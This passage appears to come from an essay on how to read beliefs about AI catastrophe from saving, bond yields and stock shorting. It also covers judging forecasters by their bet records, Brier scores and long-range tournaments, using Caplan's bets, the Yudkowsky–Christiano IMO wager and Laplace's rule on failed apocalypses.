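Doubt about her own judgment may explain that. Suppose Helen thinks there is an even chance that her whole way of thinking about the danger is mistaken, and that if so there is no danger. If she is right, the chance of catastrophe within ten years is 89%. Allowing for the chance that she's wrong, it is 45%. A ten-year loan at 8% is worth taking only if that chance exceeds 54%, so she should refuse it, although she might still take a one-year loan. People who fear ruin if they are wrong are often making this allowance without putting a number on it. But they should also make it in their public forecasts.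 If Helen turns down the loan for this reason, she should tell an interviewer that the chance of catastrophe within ten years is 45%, not 89%.

Uncertainty about the date has a similar effect. A pessimist can be 90% sure that AI will eventually kill everyone and still think it probably won't happen in the next fifteen years. She may put the chance of it happening in the coming year at 1% or less, in which case she should go on saving. Camping's followers were an exception because they named the day, and the media reported that some of them emptied their bank accounts.

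Many people who worry about an AI catastrophe also want to prevent it. A losing card player does best to play as if the cards that could still save her will come up. A researcher who thinks this way plans for the futures in which her work succeeds, and in those she will have to repay her debts and live on her savings. This is a convincing reason not to spend borrowed money on holidays, but a much less convincing reason not to borrow at all. If money spent on research or campaigning now could change the outcome, she should be keener than anyone to spend it early, which was Colbourn's argument for taking Grilo's 10,000 euros.

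So Caplan's observation counts against people who claim to expect the end of the world within two or three years and have good credit, but don't borrow. There can't be many of them. For everyone else, saving and borrowing as usual is sensible even if they hold quite alarming beliefs.

### Reading a hazard rate from a bond

Even if we can't see individual pessimists' accounts, their combined saving and borrowing should show up in interest rates. If many people stopped saving because they expected to die, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract the remaining savings.

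Consider a saver who gives up a dollar today and receives 1 + *r* dollars next year, after inflation. Three things make next year's money worth less to her. She is impatient, and discounts it by a rate *ρ*. She may not live to spend it, because the world ends with probability *h*. And if the economy grows at a rate *g*, she will probably be richer next year and need the money less. Let *σ* measure how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When *σ* is 1, each doubling of spending is worth the same to her. She is willing to lend only if the interest makes up for all of this, and for small values that means

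*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *σg*.

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after the same Frank Ramsey who measured beliefs by bets. They usually count the hazard rate as part of the impatience.

A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is a hazard rate of about 1.05% a year, so it raises the real interest rate by about one percentage point. If a bond that pays 100 dollars in ten years would cost 74 dollars in a safe world, people who think there is a 10% chance that nobody will collect should pay 10% less for it, or about 67 dollars, which means a higher interest rate. Higher expected growth can also raise the rate. The table assumes impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and a *σ* of 1.

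| Chance of extinction within ten years | Real interest rate | Growth that would give the same rate with no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| 90% | 29.7% | 28.4% |

We therefore can't tell from a high interest rate whether investors expect catastrophe or rapid growth. Chow and colleagues built their argument on this: transformative AI would either kill everyone or make the economy grow explosively, and both prospects should push rates up. But long-term rates were low. The real rate on American thirty-year bonds was below zero in March 2022 and ended that year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets had made a mistake worth at least a trillion dollars to anyone who could exploit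 it.

The American ten-year real interest rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. Under the Ramsey rule, that rate implies that investors saw at most a 15% chance of extinction within ten years, and the chance would be that high only if they had no impatience and expected no growth. With more ordinary values for impatience and growth, the rate should have been about 3% even in a perfectly safe world. The actual rate was lower, so none of it can be attributed to fear of extinction, which suggests that something was holding rates down.

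Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), tests the part of the rule that concerns growth. Inflation-linked bonds and surveys of inflation expectations from 89 countries both indicate that real rates are higher when people expect faster growth, contrary to some earlier research. There is almost no evidence for testing the part that concerns extinction. Chow and colleagues searched for studies of real interest rates and existential risk and found essentially none. The version of the paper circulated in 2026 also allows for uncertainty. If investors become less sure how rich they will be, they may save more as a precaution, which can lower rates.

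Uncertainty matters most when the feared catastrophe leaves survivors. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that everyone becomes half as rich but bonds still pay. With a *σ* of 1, a dollar would be worth twice as much to people after the disaster, so demand for bonds rises and the real rate falls by about one percentage point. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise the rate by the same amount. If investors expected both, the effects would cancel, and an observer of the bond market would wrongly conclude that they expected neither.

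Growth raises a similar problem because, as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) puts it, economic growth "is not really one thing." If growth means more of what people already buy, they will value an extra dollar less when they are rich, so they have less reason to save now. If it means treatments that add thirty healthy years to a life, they may save more now to have as much money as possible when those treatments arrive.

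### Profits that come too late

The argument from low rates also depends on investors who know better trading until prices are right. Suppose Ivan is sure that AI will kill everyone in ten years, and other investors disagree. He borrows a bond that pays 100 dollars in thirty years and sells it for 62, the price at a real rate of 1.6%. If other investors come to share his fears within five years and the rate rises to 4%, he can buy the bond back for 37 dollars and keep most of the difference. If they never do, the bond will cost 67 dollars after five years and 73 after ten, so the trade will lose him money for the rest of his life even if his forecast is right.

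A correct forecast of extinction therefore pays only if other people come to believe it while there is still time to spend the profit. Ivan has to predict their opinions as well as the catastrophe. If he thinks they will notice nothing until the last week, he has no reason to trade, and the price never reflects what he knows. He could still gain by borrowing long-term and spending the money, as Chow and colleagues recommend to philanthropists who think the market is wrong. But he could spend only as much on pleasure or good works as his own credit allows, and a few thousand people doing the same wouldn't move the market for government debt.

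Chow and colleagues suggest thinking of an asset price, crudely, as an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Suppose people who hold 5% of all wealth think there is a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, and everyone else thinks there is no chance. The weighted average is a 2.5% chance, which raises the real rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. Rates move by that much in an ordinary month for reasons unrelated to AI.

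Low rates in 2022 are therefore fairly good evidence that most wealthy investors did not expect extinction or an enormous boom soon, though they may not have considered either possibility. In an interview recorded in March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth weren't showing up in interest rates.

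### Bond yields around new AI models

Many things influence the level of interest rates, so one way to isolate the effect of AI is to look at how rates change when there is news about it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses the releases of major new models as the news. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If investors took these releases as a sign of explosive growth or of doom, the Ramsey rule implies that long-term yields, the interest rates on long-dated bonds, should have risen.

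Some Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point, on average, around a model's release and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model.

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how yields moved around them. After allowing for the many bonds they had looked at, a movement as large as the real one had about a 4% chance of occurring by accident in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and a 13% chance in a window of 30. The result remains statistically significant when any single release is left out, but not when certain pairs or trios are. The evidence is suggestive, but the market is noisy and thirty releases aren't many, especially since sixteen of them came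 in one year and their windows overlap.

They then divided the releases by how forecasts on Metaculus changed around them. The median forecast date for general artificial intelligence moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17. Investors therefore seem to have reacted to faster progress in AI, but in the opposite direction to the one the simple theory predicts.

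If the Ramsey rule is right, the average release must have persuaded investors that yearly consumption growth would be 0.049 percentage points lower, or that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome was 0.098 points lower. Andrews and Farboodi define an extreme outcome as anything that makes money useless, whether extinction or a utopia of unlimited plenty. It would be strange if news of faster progress had made both extinction and utopia seem less likely. Thirty reductions of 0.098 points would also total almost 3 points, so unless the perceived chance rose between releases, investors in 2022 must have expected about a one in four chance of an extreme outcome within ten years. Real interest rates that year were too low for this.

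There is also direct evidence that something other than a changed chance of extinction or utopia affected bond prices. Ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds would both be useless in either outcome, so a change in its probability should move their prices in the same proportion. Around the releases, long-dated ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones.

Other economists have tried to explain how yields could fall while investors expected more from AI. Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), drops the assumption that everyone gains equally from AI. As Andrews and Farboodi summarize it, good news about AI shifts wealth toward households that own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to have less to spend. Those households want safety, so they bid up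 bond prices, which lowers yields. In Maresca's baseline, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero.

A year earlier, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, had found the opposite. In that model, AI shifts income from workers to whoever controls the machines, and each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Expecting this shift is enough to raise one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. Both models are coherent, but they differ in who gets the gains and what people can do about it beforehand. An observer who wants to infer beliefs from bond yields has to know which model is closer to the truth, and can't work that out from the yields alone.

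Kung, Lustig and Paron offer a more mundane explanation, which Andrews and Farboodi report. If AI makes the economy grow, the American government will collect more tax and repay its debts more easily, so Treasury bonds become safer and investors accept a lower yield. The fall in yields would then be a sign of optimism. But if this fully explained the fall, Treasury yields should have fallen further than corporate ones. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around the same releases, and the gap between the two didn't widen. The price of insurance against an American default within five years hardly moved either, although lenders may be more worried about what happens after that.

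Andrews and Farboodi's conclusions have changed along with their sample. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) carried an abstract from the first year, covering releases in 2023 and 2024, and answered the title question "No." In the 2026 version, they report the same kind of fall in yields but take it as a sign that investors may well take transformative AI seriously. The data show that yields react to AI but very little about why, so they are of limited help in judging whether investors are afraid of it.

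### Why pessimists don't short the market

As a simpler test, Tyler Cowen has asked people who think AI will end the world whether they are short the market. Shorting a share means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later, which makes money if the price falls. Cowen's question implies that people who expect such a catastrophe should be betting against the companies it would destroy.

The risk of extinction alone is no reason to short shares. Suppose Jill thinks there is a 20% chance that the world will end this year, and that otherwise shares will rise by 8%. If she shorts 100 dollars' worth, she loses 8 dollars if the world survives, and if it ends she can't collect or spend any winnings. If she owns the shares instead, she gains 8 dollars if the world survives, which is the only case in which she can spend the money. She should therefore own the shares, and this would still be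 true if she thought the chance of extinction was 90%. A pessimist about AI may have more reason than most to hold technology shares, if she expects the companies to make a great deal of money before their products kill everyone.

Cowen has a stronger argument if the danger becomes obvious some time before the end. Share prices would then collapse while short sellers still had time to enjoy their profits. Suppose prices would fall by 40% if there were a panic this year and rise by 8% if there were not. Shorting would break even if the chance of a panic were one in six. Jill needs to estimate the probability that other investors will be badly frightened within the year and that the world will last long enough afterwards for her to buy the shares back. She may be almost certain that AI will cause extinction and still put that probability at 5%, because she expects no warning or thinks investors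 would ignore one. If she expects a year or two of mounting alarm, Cowen can fairly ask what she has done about it. She could reply that she doesn't know which year the panic will come, and that a short position loses money every year until it does.

In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, the investment analysis firm BCA Research told its clients that there was a 10% chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war within the next twelve months. It also advised them to stay favorable to shares over the same period. BCA reasoned that if a missile was on its way, it wouldn't matter what was in anyone's portfolio, so from a purely financial point of view investors should largely ignore the risk, however much they cared about it otherwise. It did warn that markets might panic within weeks even if the war never came, because clients would live to see that loss. Over the full year, a client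 who accepted both the forecast and the advice would have held much the same shares as someone who had never considered nuclear war.

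## A record of bets compared with a record of public statements

A client deciding whether to trust BCA's 10% would do better to look at how the firm's earlier forecasts turned out than at its investment advice. Few forecasters leave a list that anybody can check, but Caplan does because he publishes his bets.

### Caplan's winning streak

Caplan (2016) lists 22 of his bets going back to 2007, with their terms, dates and results. He had won nine and lost none, and the other 13 were unresolved. The subjects included inflation, gasoline prices, deaths from Ebola in the United States, India's birth rate and the survival of the euro. By January 2020 he had won 20 out of 20, according to Econlib (2020). In *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, the statistician Andrew Gelman puts the later count at 23 out of 23, citing a list that runs to 2021.

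Caplan compares a single bet to a tennis match, which the weaker player sometimes wins, and a betting record to a tennis ranking. He argues that someone who wins 14 out of 14 bets "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment."

The significance of a winning record depends on how hard the bets were. A person who only backs events with a 95% chance will win 9.5 out of ten bets on average, and has a 60% chance of winning all ten and a 31% chance of winning 23 in a row. The first bet on Caplan's list was easier than that. He bet $200 against $1 that Ron Paul, a Republican congressman with a devoted following, would not be the next president, which implies a probability of 99.5%.

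But most of his bets were at even money. Of the nine he had won by 2016, six had an implied probability of 50%, two were above 97%, and one was at 9%. If those had been the true chances and the outcomes were independent, he would have had about a 1 in 730 chance of winning all nine. So Caplan is right that luck is a poor explanation, and the odds must have been too generous to him. However, those odds came from people who had agreed to bet against him, who aren't a random sample of informed opinion.

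In September 2013 Cowen gave Caplan 10 to 1 that American unemployment would stay at or above 5% for the next twenty years. Cowen needed to be 91% sure of this to break even, and the rate fell below 5% in less than three years. Caplan only needed to think the chance of such a fall was better than 9%. He beat an opponent who was far too confident, and he could have done so without foreseeing the recovery.

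A loss can be just as hard to interpret, and Caplan is about to lose a bet. In 2014 the economist Yoram Bauman staked $1,000 against Caplan's $333.33 that the world would be more than 0.05°C warmer on average in 2015–2029 than in 2000–2014. Bauman's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2026) puts the average for the first eleven years at 1.01°C above that of the twentieth century, well above the 0.68°C threshold for him to win. For Caplan to win, the last four years would have to average more than 1.2°C cooler than the previous eleven.

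Caplan's break-even probability was 25%, so he could have made this bet while expecting to lose. But he had asked for only 2 to 1, which suggests he gave flat temperatures at least a one in three chance. That was a bad estimate in 2014, when climate scientists were projecting about 0.2°C of warming per decade. In a tally of wins and losses, it will appear as one loss, the same as if he had been 99% sure.

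### The exam bet

Caplan has another bet going badly, this one about AI. In January 2023, ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, on his labor economics midterm. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, was surprised that Caplan held this against ChatGPT. Barnett pointed out in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that computers had long struggled to understand basic sentences.

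In *AI Bet!*, Caplan set out the terms of a bet in which he and Barnett each staked 500 dollars. By 30 January 2029, an AI of Barnett's choice will take Caplan's six most recent midterms, once each. Barnett wins if it gets an A or A− on at least five. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, who can throw out an exam and substitute an older one. Barnett paid his 500 dollars in advance. Caplan argued mainly from a base rate, writing that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold and deliver too little.

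Three months later a reader gave the same exam to GPT-4. Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73, an A, and would have come fourth in the class. He suspected that his blog post was in the training data, but friends assured him that it wasn't. GPT-4 then got another A on an exam he had just written, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. By early 2025 traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave him a 7% chance of winning, a figure listed beside *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

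When Caplan announced the bet, one reader pointed out that somebody who always applies the base rate will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters. A tally of right and wrong predictions gives that one miss in twenty the same weight as each of the nineteen technologies he correctly dismissed.

### Scoring bets and probabilities by the same rule

Suppose Karl has made four bets and won them all. Lena never bets, but she has published probabilities for the same four events and two others. The table shows Brier scores for both of them, where lower is better, treating the implied probability of each of Karl's bets as his forecast.

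| Event | Did it happen? | Karl's implied probability | Karl's score | Lena's stated probability | Lena's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.04 |
| B | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 70% | 0.09 |
| C | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.01 |
| D | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| E | No | No bet | None | 70% | 0.49 |
| F | No | No bet | None | 40% | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.136 | | 0.132 |

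Karl and Lena look about equally good, but Karl's numbers are only the lowest probabilities at which he would have taken the bets. If he actually believed 90%, 90%, 95% and 99%, his score on the four events was 0.006, against Lena's 0.036, which would make him a much better forecaster.

We also don't know what he thought about the other two events. Perhaps he was 80% sure of E and 70% sure of F but couldn't find anyone to bet with. His average over all six would then be 0.19, clearly worse than Lena's. We can't tell from his record of four wins out of four which of these is true.

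Caplan's list has the same gaps. One of Gelman's readers pointed out that Caplan has never said how many bets he has turned down. The list also omits bets that he offered and nobody took, some of which appear in Metaculus's series of questions on his wagers.

He partly answers this with what he calls the Bettors' Oath, a promise to bet on any public statement he makes or else retract it. If he keeps to this, his opponents choose which statements to challenge, so he can't hold back the weak ones. But he still decides what to say in public and what odds to offer on it.

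### Finding someone to bet against

Gelman thinks Caplan's trick is to judge well which bets to take. People come to him with strong, unrealistic opinions, and he turns them into bets. In the winter before the 2016 election, for example, Steve Pearlstein bet him 50 dollars at even money that Ted Cruz would win the Republican nomination. A reader of Econlib (2016) asked why Pearlstein hadn't gone to an anonymous prediction market, where the odds were far better. The reader's explanation was that people get something besides money from betting with Caplan.

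Now suppose Mia knows nothing about politics but can look up market prices. When the market gives an event a 95% chance and someone offers to bet her at even odds that it won't happen, she accepts. She has a 31% chance of winning all of her first 23 bets, using only public prices and her skill at finding people who haven't checked them.

In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, Caplan rejects the suggestion that he just takes whichever side a betting market would take. He says that often no such market exists, so he still has to work out what its price would be. At least one of his wins supports him. After the 2016 election, he risked $350 to win $100 that Donald Trump would serve out his term, which implies a 78% chance. According to Econlib, a market that opened later offered much better odds on the same outcome from late 2017 to mid-2018. Its traders were more doubtful than Caplan's opponent had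 been that Trump would finish his term, which he did.

In another post, Caplan (2021) says that he can win without a theory of everything, as long as he knows one disputed fact about the future and finds opponents honest enough to bet on it. This seems accurate, and it describes a narrower talent than superior knowledge and judgment in general.

That talent may still be relevant to forecasts about the end of the world. Yudkowsky told skeptics in the comments at Econlib (2017) that Caplan wins a lot of bets and that this means something important. If people with dramatic opinions have lost to Caplan 23 times, the next person with one should at least check their reasoning again. How much they should worry depends on how closely they resemble the previous 23. Bauman and Barnett also had strong opinions and liked Caplan's terms, and both are well ahead.

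Some of the wins were also close. In 2008 Caplan bet 100 dollars that no large member would officially leave the European Union before 1 January 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but didn't leave until 31 January 2020, so he won by a month. His readers have argued about whether he deserved to win. One said the real dispute was whether the union was about to collapse, so Caplan would have lost only on a technicality if Britain had left before the deadline. Another thought one country's departure was a very bad proxy for collapse.

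### The price of five metals

The best-known bet between academics raises the same question about proxies. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The economist Julian Simon thought scarcity leads people to find new deposits and substitutes, so raw materials get cheaper in the long run. In 1980 he challenged his critics to choose any raw materials and bet on their prices.

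Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the same quantities cost more ten years later, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if the metals cost less, they would pay him.

The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07. American consumer prices had risen by about 58%, so the metals would have had to cost about $1,580 to keep their value. The size of the check implies that they cost about $1,004, which was 36% less than a decade earlier after inflation, but almost the same before adjusting for it.

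Two later papers examined whether Simon was lucky. In *Luck or skill?* (2010), Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski ran the same bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 61% of the time. In *Luck or Insight?* (2020), Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy repeated the exercise and found that Simon would have won about 70% of the time.

Kiel and colleagues disagree with Pooley and Tupy mainly because the two groups measure cheapness differently. Kiel and colleagues adjusted prices for inflation, as the bettors had. Pooley and Tupy calculated how long a person has to work to buy the metals, and wages have generally risen faster than prices. If the metals became 15% more expensive after inflation over ten years while real wages grew by 2% a year, Ehrlich would win under the original terms. But real wages would have risen by about 22%,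 so a worker could buy the same metals with about 6% less work, and Simon would win on Pooley and Tupy's measure.

Working time is probably closer to what Simon cared about, but he didn't bet on it, and using it favors him from the start. The original terms are the right ones for judging whether he was lucky in 1980. Even on those terms, 61% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the periods overlap. The one from 1979 to 1989, for example, shares nine years with the one from 1980 to 1990. Only ten separate decades fit between 1900 and 2008, and six wins out of ten could happen by chance.

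Simon's record also omits bets he refused. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet him on fifteen trends, including rising temperatures and more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on human welfare itself rather than on conditions that might affect it. That distinction is reasonable, but his earlier bet on the prices of tungsten and other metals wasn't a bet on human welfare itself either.

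### Scoring what people say

Forecasters make far more public statements than bets, but a statement can't be scored until someone decides what it meant. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility." Sherman Kent, who ran the office, had meant about 65%. When he asked his colleagues, who had all agreed on the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner retell the story in *Superforecasting* (2015). Leaving out the date helps a forecaster even more. If someone claims that machines will eventually replace most workers, the claim may come true, but there is no date by which it will have failed.

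Tetlock's solution was to make people give numbers. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts over some twenty years. On average they did worse than simple rules such as assuming recent trends would continue, and the experts the media consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than the rest. Few of them could have learned this from their own articles, because hardly any of the predictions there included a number.

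In *The Prediction Archive*, Tabarrok (2026) describes a public database that uses AI to extract tens of thousands of predictions and check them against events. He was surprised to find himself the top-ranked individual in the world. The ranking uses the Wilson score, which is roughly the lowest success rate consistent with a person's results. Under the usual 95% version, 23 correct predictions out of 23 give a score of 86%, and 180 out of 200 give 85%. Caplan had a higher success rate than Tabarrok but ranked lower because he had made fewer predictions.

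Tabarrok advises taking the numbers with a grain of salt, since some of what the AI counts as predictions seem to be remarks about current events. The score also ignores difficulty. Someone who makes 200 safe predictions will rank above someone who makes 200 hard ones, just as in a tally of bets. (Tabarrok also took Caplan's side against Bauman, at 5 to 1, and looks certain to lose.)

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from a smaller site called AI Forecast Ledger, grades the most prominent predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of eleven. Only the prediction that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four that proved false were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

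One in five is a very poor rate, but predictions that attract attention are unlikely to be a fair sample of what these people expected. It is also doubtful that the last miss should count as one, because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents *may* join the workforce in 2025. If he meant a 50% chance, he should get a Brier score of 0.25 whether they did or not.

Despite these difficulties, public statements can include the reasoning that bets leave out. Simon explained in his books why metals got cheaper, which no one could learn from the check Ehrlich sent him. Readers can examine an explanation like this years before the outcome is known, and Kant treated such an examination as a test of a person's grounds, separate from betting. A forecaster can also write about many subjects in the time it takes to agree on the terms of one bet.

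Statements are especially useful for conditional claims, such as that a pause in AI development would halve the risk of catastrophe. A bet on what happens after a pause has to be called off if no pause happens. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says prediction markets have been slow to try such questions partly because refunding everybody's money is troublesome. Even if the pause happens, nobody will see what would have happened without it, so the claim can never be scored, and readers can judge it only by the reasons given for it.

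### Yudkowsky's bets and statements

Yudkowsky had lost two large bets before his 2017 bet with Caplan. He has since done better in an exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to develop more gradually than Yudkowsky does. In late 2021 each gave a probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

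Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money on whether an AI would win gold at the IMO. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano proposed that the winner should get credit in proportion to how much more probable he had considered the outcome. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so if it happened, someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, which is one bit of evidence. If no AI won gold, an outcome to which Christiano gave 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, the ratio would favor Christiano by only 1.1 to 1, or about an eighth of a bit.

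In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet. Yudkowsky had also thought an AI would probably not win gold. His Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

A shift from 50:50 to 67:33 is probably too large. One commenter suggested a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 instead of 2, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question. Suppose there is a one in four chance that their figures reflected their general views about AI, and a three in four chance that the figures were guesses and both men's general views implied 12%. On average, Yudkowsky's view then implies a 13% chance of the medal and Christiano's implies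 11%, so a reader who started at 50:50 should move to 54:46.

The medal may not have meant much. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that five of the six problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything an AI had solved. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, which he considered a better test.

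He had also written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. So a gold medal was important evidence to him about AI, but weak evidence about which of the two men to trust. He warned that it would reveal little about their deeper disagreements. They had looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found no clear case that would be settled before the world ended.

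In June 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel published an audit of Yudkowsky's older statements, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He argued that people were relying too heavily on Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger from AI. Garfinkel's examples included Yudkowsky's belief in 1999 that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably wipe out humanity, and his later hope that his own small team might build advanced AI within about a decade.

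Some readers replied that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he held the earliest of these views and had long since disowned them. They also said the list left out what he got right, especially that he took the dangers of AI seriously long before most researchers did. An early mistake does tell us less about a man who has changed his methods, but someone who asks people to trust his forecast of extinction can't expect them to ignore an earlier forecast that failed. The objection about selection also has some force, since a critic choosing examples will tend to find misses. Caplan's inventory leans toward wins because he chooses his own bets.

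### From short questions to distant ones

Even a complete and fairly scored record would mostly cover events a few months or years away. If we use it to judge a forecast of extinction, we have to assume that people who are good at predicting near events are also good at predicting distant ones.

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons or have their borders redrawn within 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that the specialists beat the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders. This is mildly encouraging, because forecasts held up better at long range on the subject where the specialists had an advantage at short range. But nuclear status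 and borders mostly stay the same for decades, which makes them easier to forecast than an unprecedented catastrophe.

A more direct test comes from a tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 subject experts and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, so the institute could compare people's accuracy on those questions with their beliefs about extinction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations were all close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones.

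This may partly be because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose the true correlation between skill and worry is 0.3, but skill explains only a quarter of the variation in people's scores and luck explains the rest. The measured correlation would then be about 0.15, and in a group of 169 people, chance alone produces one at least that large about one time in twenty. The participants were also fairly similar in accuracy. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So the result doesn't rule out a modest link between skill and beliefs about extinction, but short-run scores don't yet support either side.

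The superforecasters' good records on other subjects did not help them much with AI. They gave a 2.3% chance to AI winning the Olympiad gold medal in 2025, and the subject experts gave it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, including the medal, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

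Alexander reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have kept underestimating AI every year. His examples include the 5% chance they gave, in the summer of 2026, that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. He also describes a test the institute ran about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. So forecasting skill may not carry over to a different subject or kind of question, even when the answer is only months away.

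Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or slow-moving trends. Over a few years, anyone who bets on things staying much as they are does well on such questions, which is how Caplan won many of his bets.

The next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1%, and the experts at 9%.

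## What survival so far says about warnings of catastrophe

Everyone who has bet that the world would still exist in a year's time has been right. Ryan Briggs, a skeptic about the dangers of AI, has made a version of the argument that present predictions of the world's end are wrong because all the earlier ones were. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a reply to him from the blog Cold Button Issues, summarizes his point: many people have predicted that gods would overturn or end the world, and as far as we know they have always been wrong.

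If a hundred prophets have each named a date when everyone will die, and all have been wrong, the next one is probably wrong too. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and you had no idea beforehand how common it was, the probability that it happens next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no successes in a hundred trials, the next prophet has about a 1% chance of being right. That is a good reason to doubt him, but a 1% chance that everyone will die would still be alarming.

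Laplace's rule also assumes that the next prophecy is like the earlier ones. People who fear AI reply that their arguments are more sophisticated, and that we can learn little about a scientist's mistakes from a preacher's. They have a point, since misreading the Bible isn't evidence about machines. But earlier prophets presumably thought their reasons were unusually good too. In a reply in the comments, Briggs put more weight on how closely the claims about AI match messianic prophecies. He also relayed Jason Wagner's suggestion that the danger may be real but so strange that people describe it with stories they already know. We would see the resemblance whether or not the danger is real, so it doesn't help much in deciding who is right.

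### What ten years of survival are worth

Nora thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% a year, and Oscar thinks it is 0.1%. The probability of surviving ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, if Nora is right, and 0.999¹⁰, or 99%, if Oscar is. So ten years of survival are about 2.8 times as probable on his view as on hers. A listener who first found the two views equally plausible should now favor Oscar's by 2.8 to 1, giving Nora's a 26% probability. A listener who was 90% sure at first that Nora was right should still be 76% sure.

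The next table shows how a listener's confidence in a high hazard rate falls as years pass without a catastrophe. The listener starts at 50% confidence and considers a rate of 0.1% a year the only alternative.

| Years survived | Confidence in 10% a year | Confidence in 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 50% |
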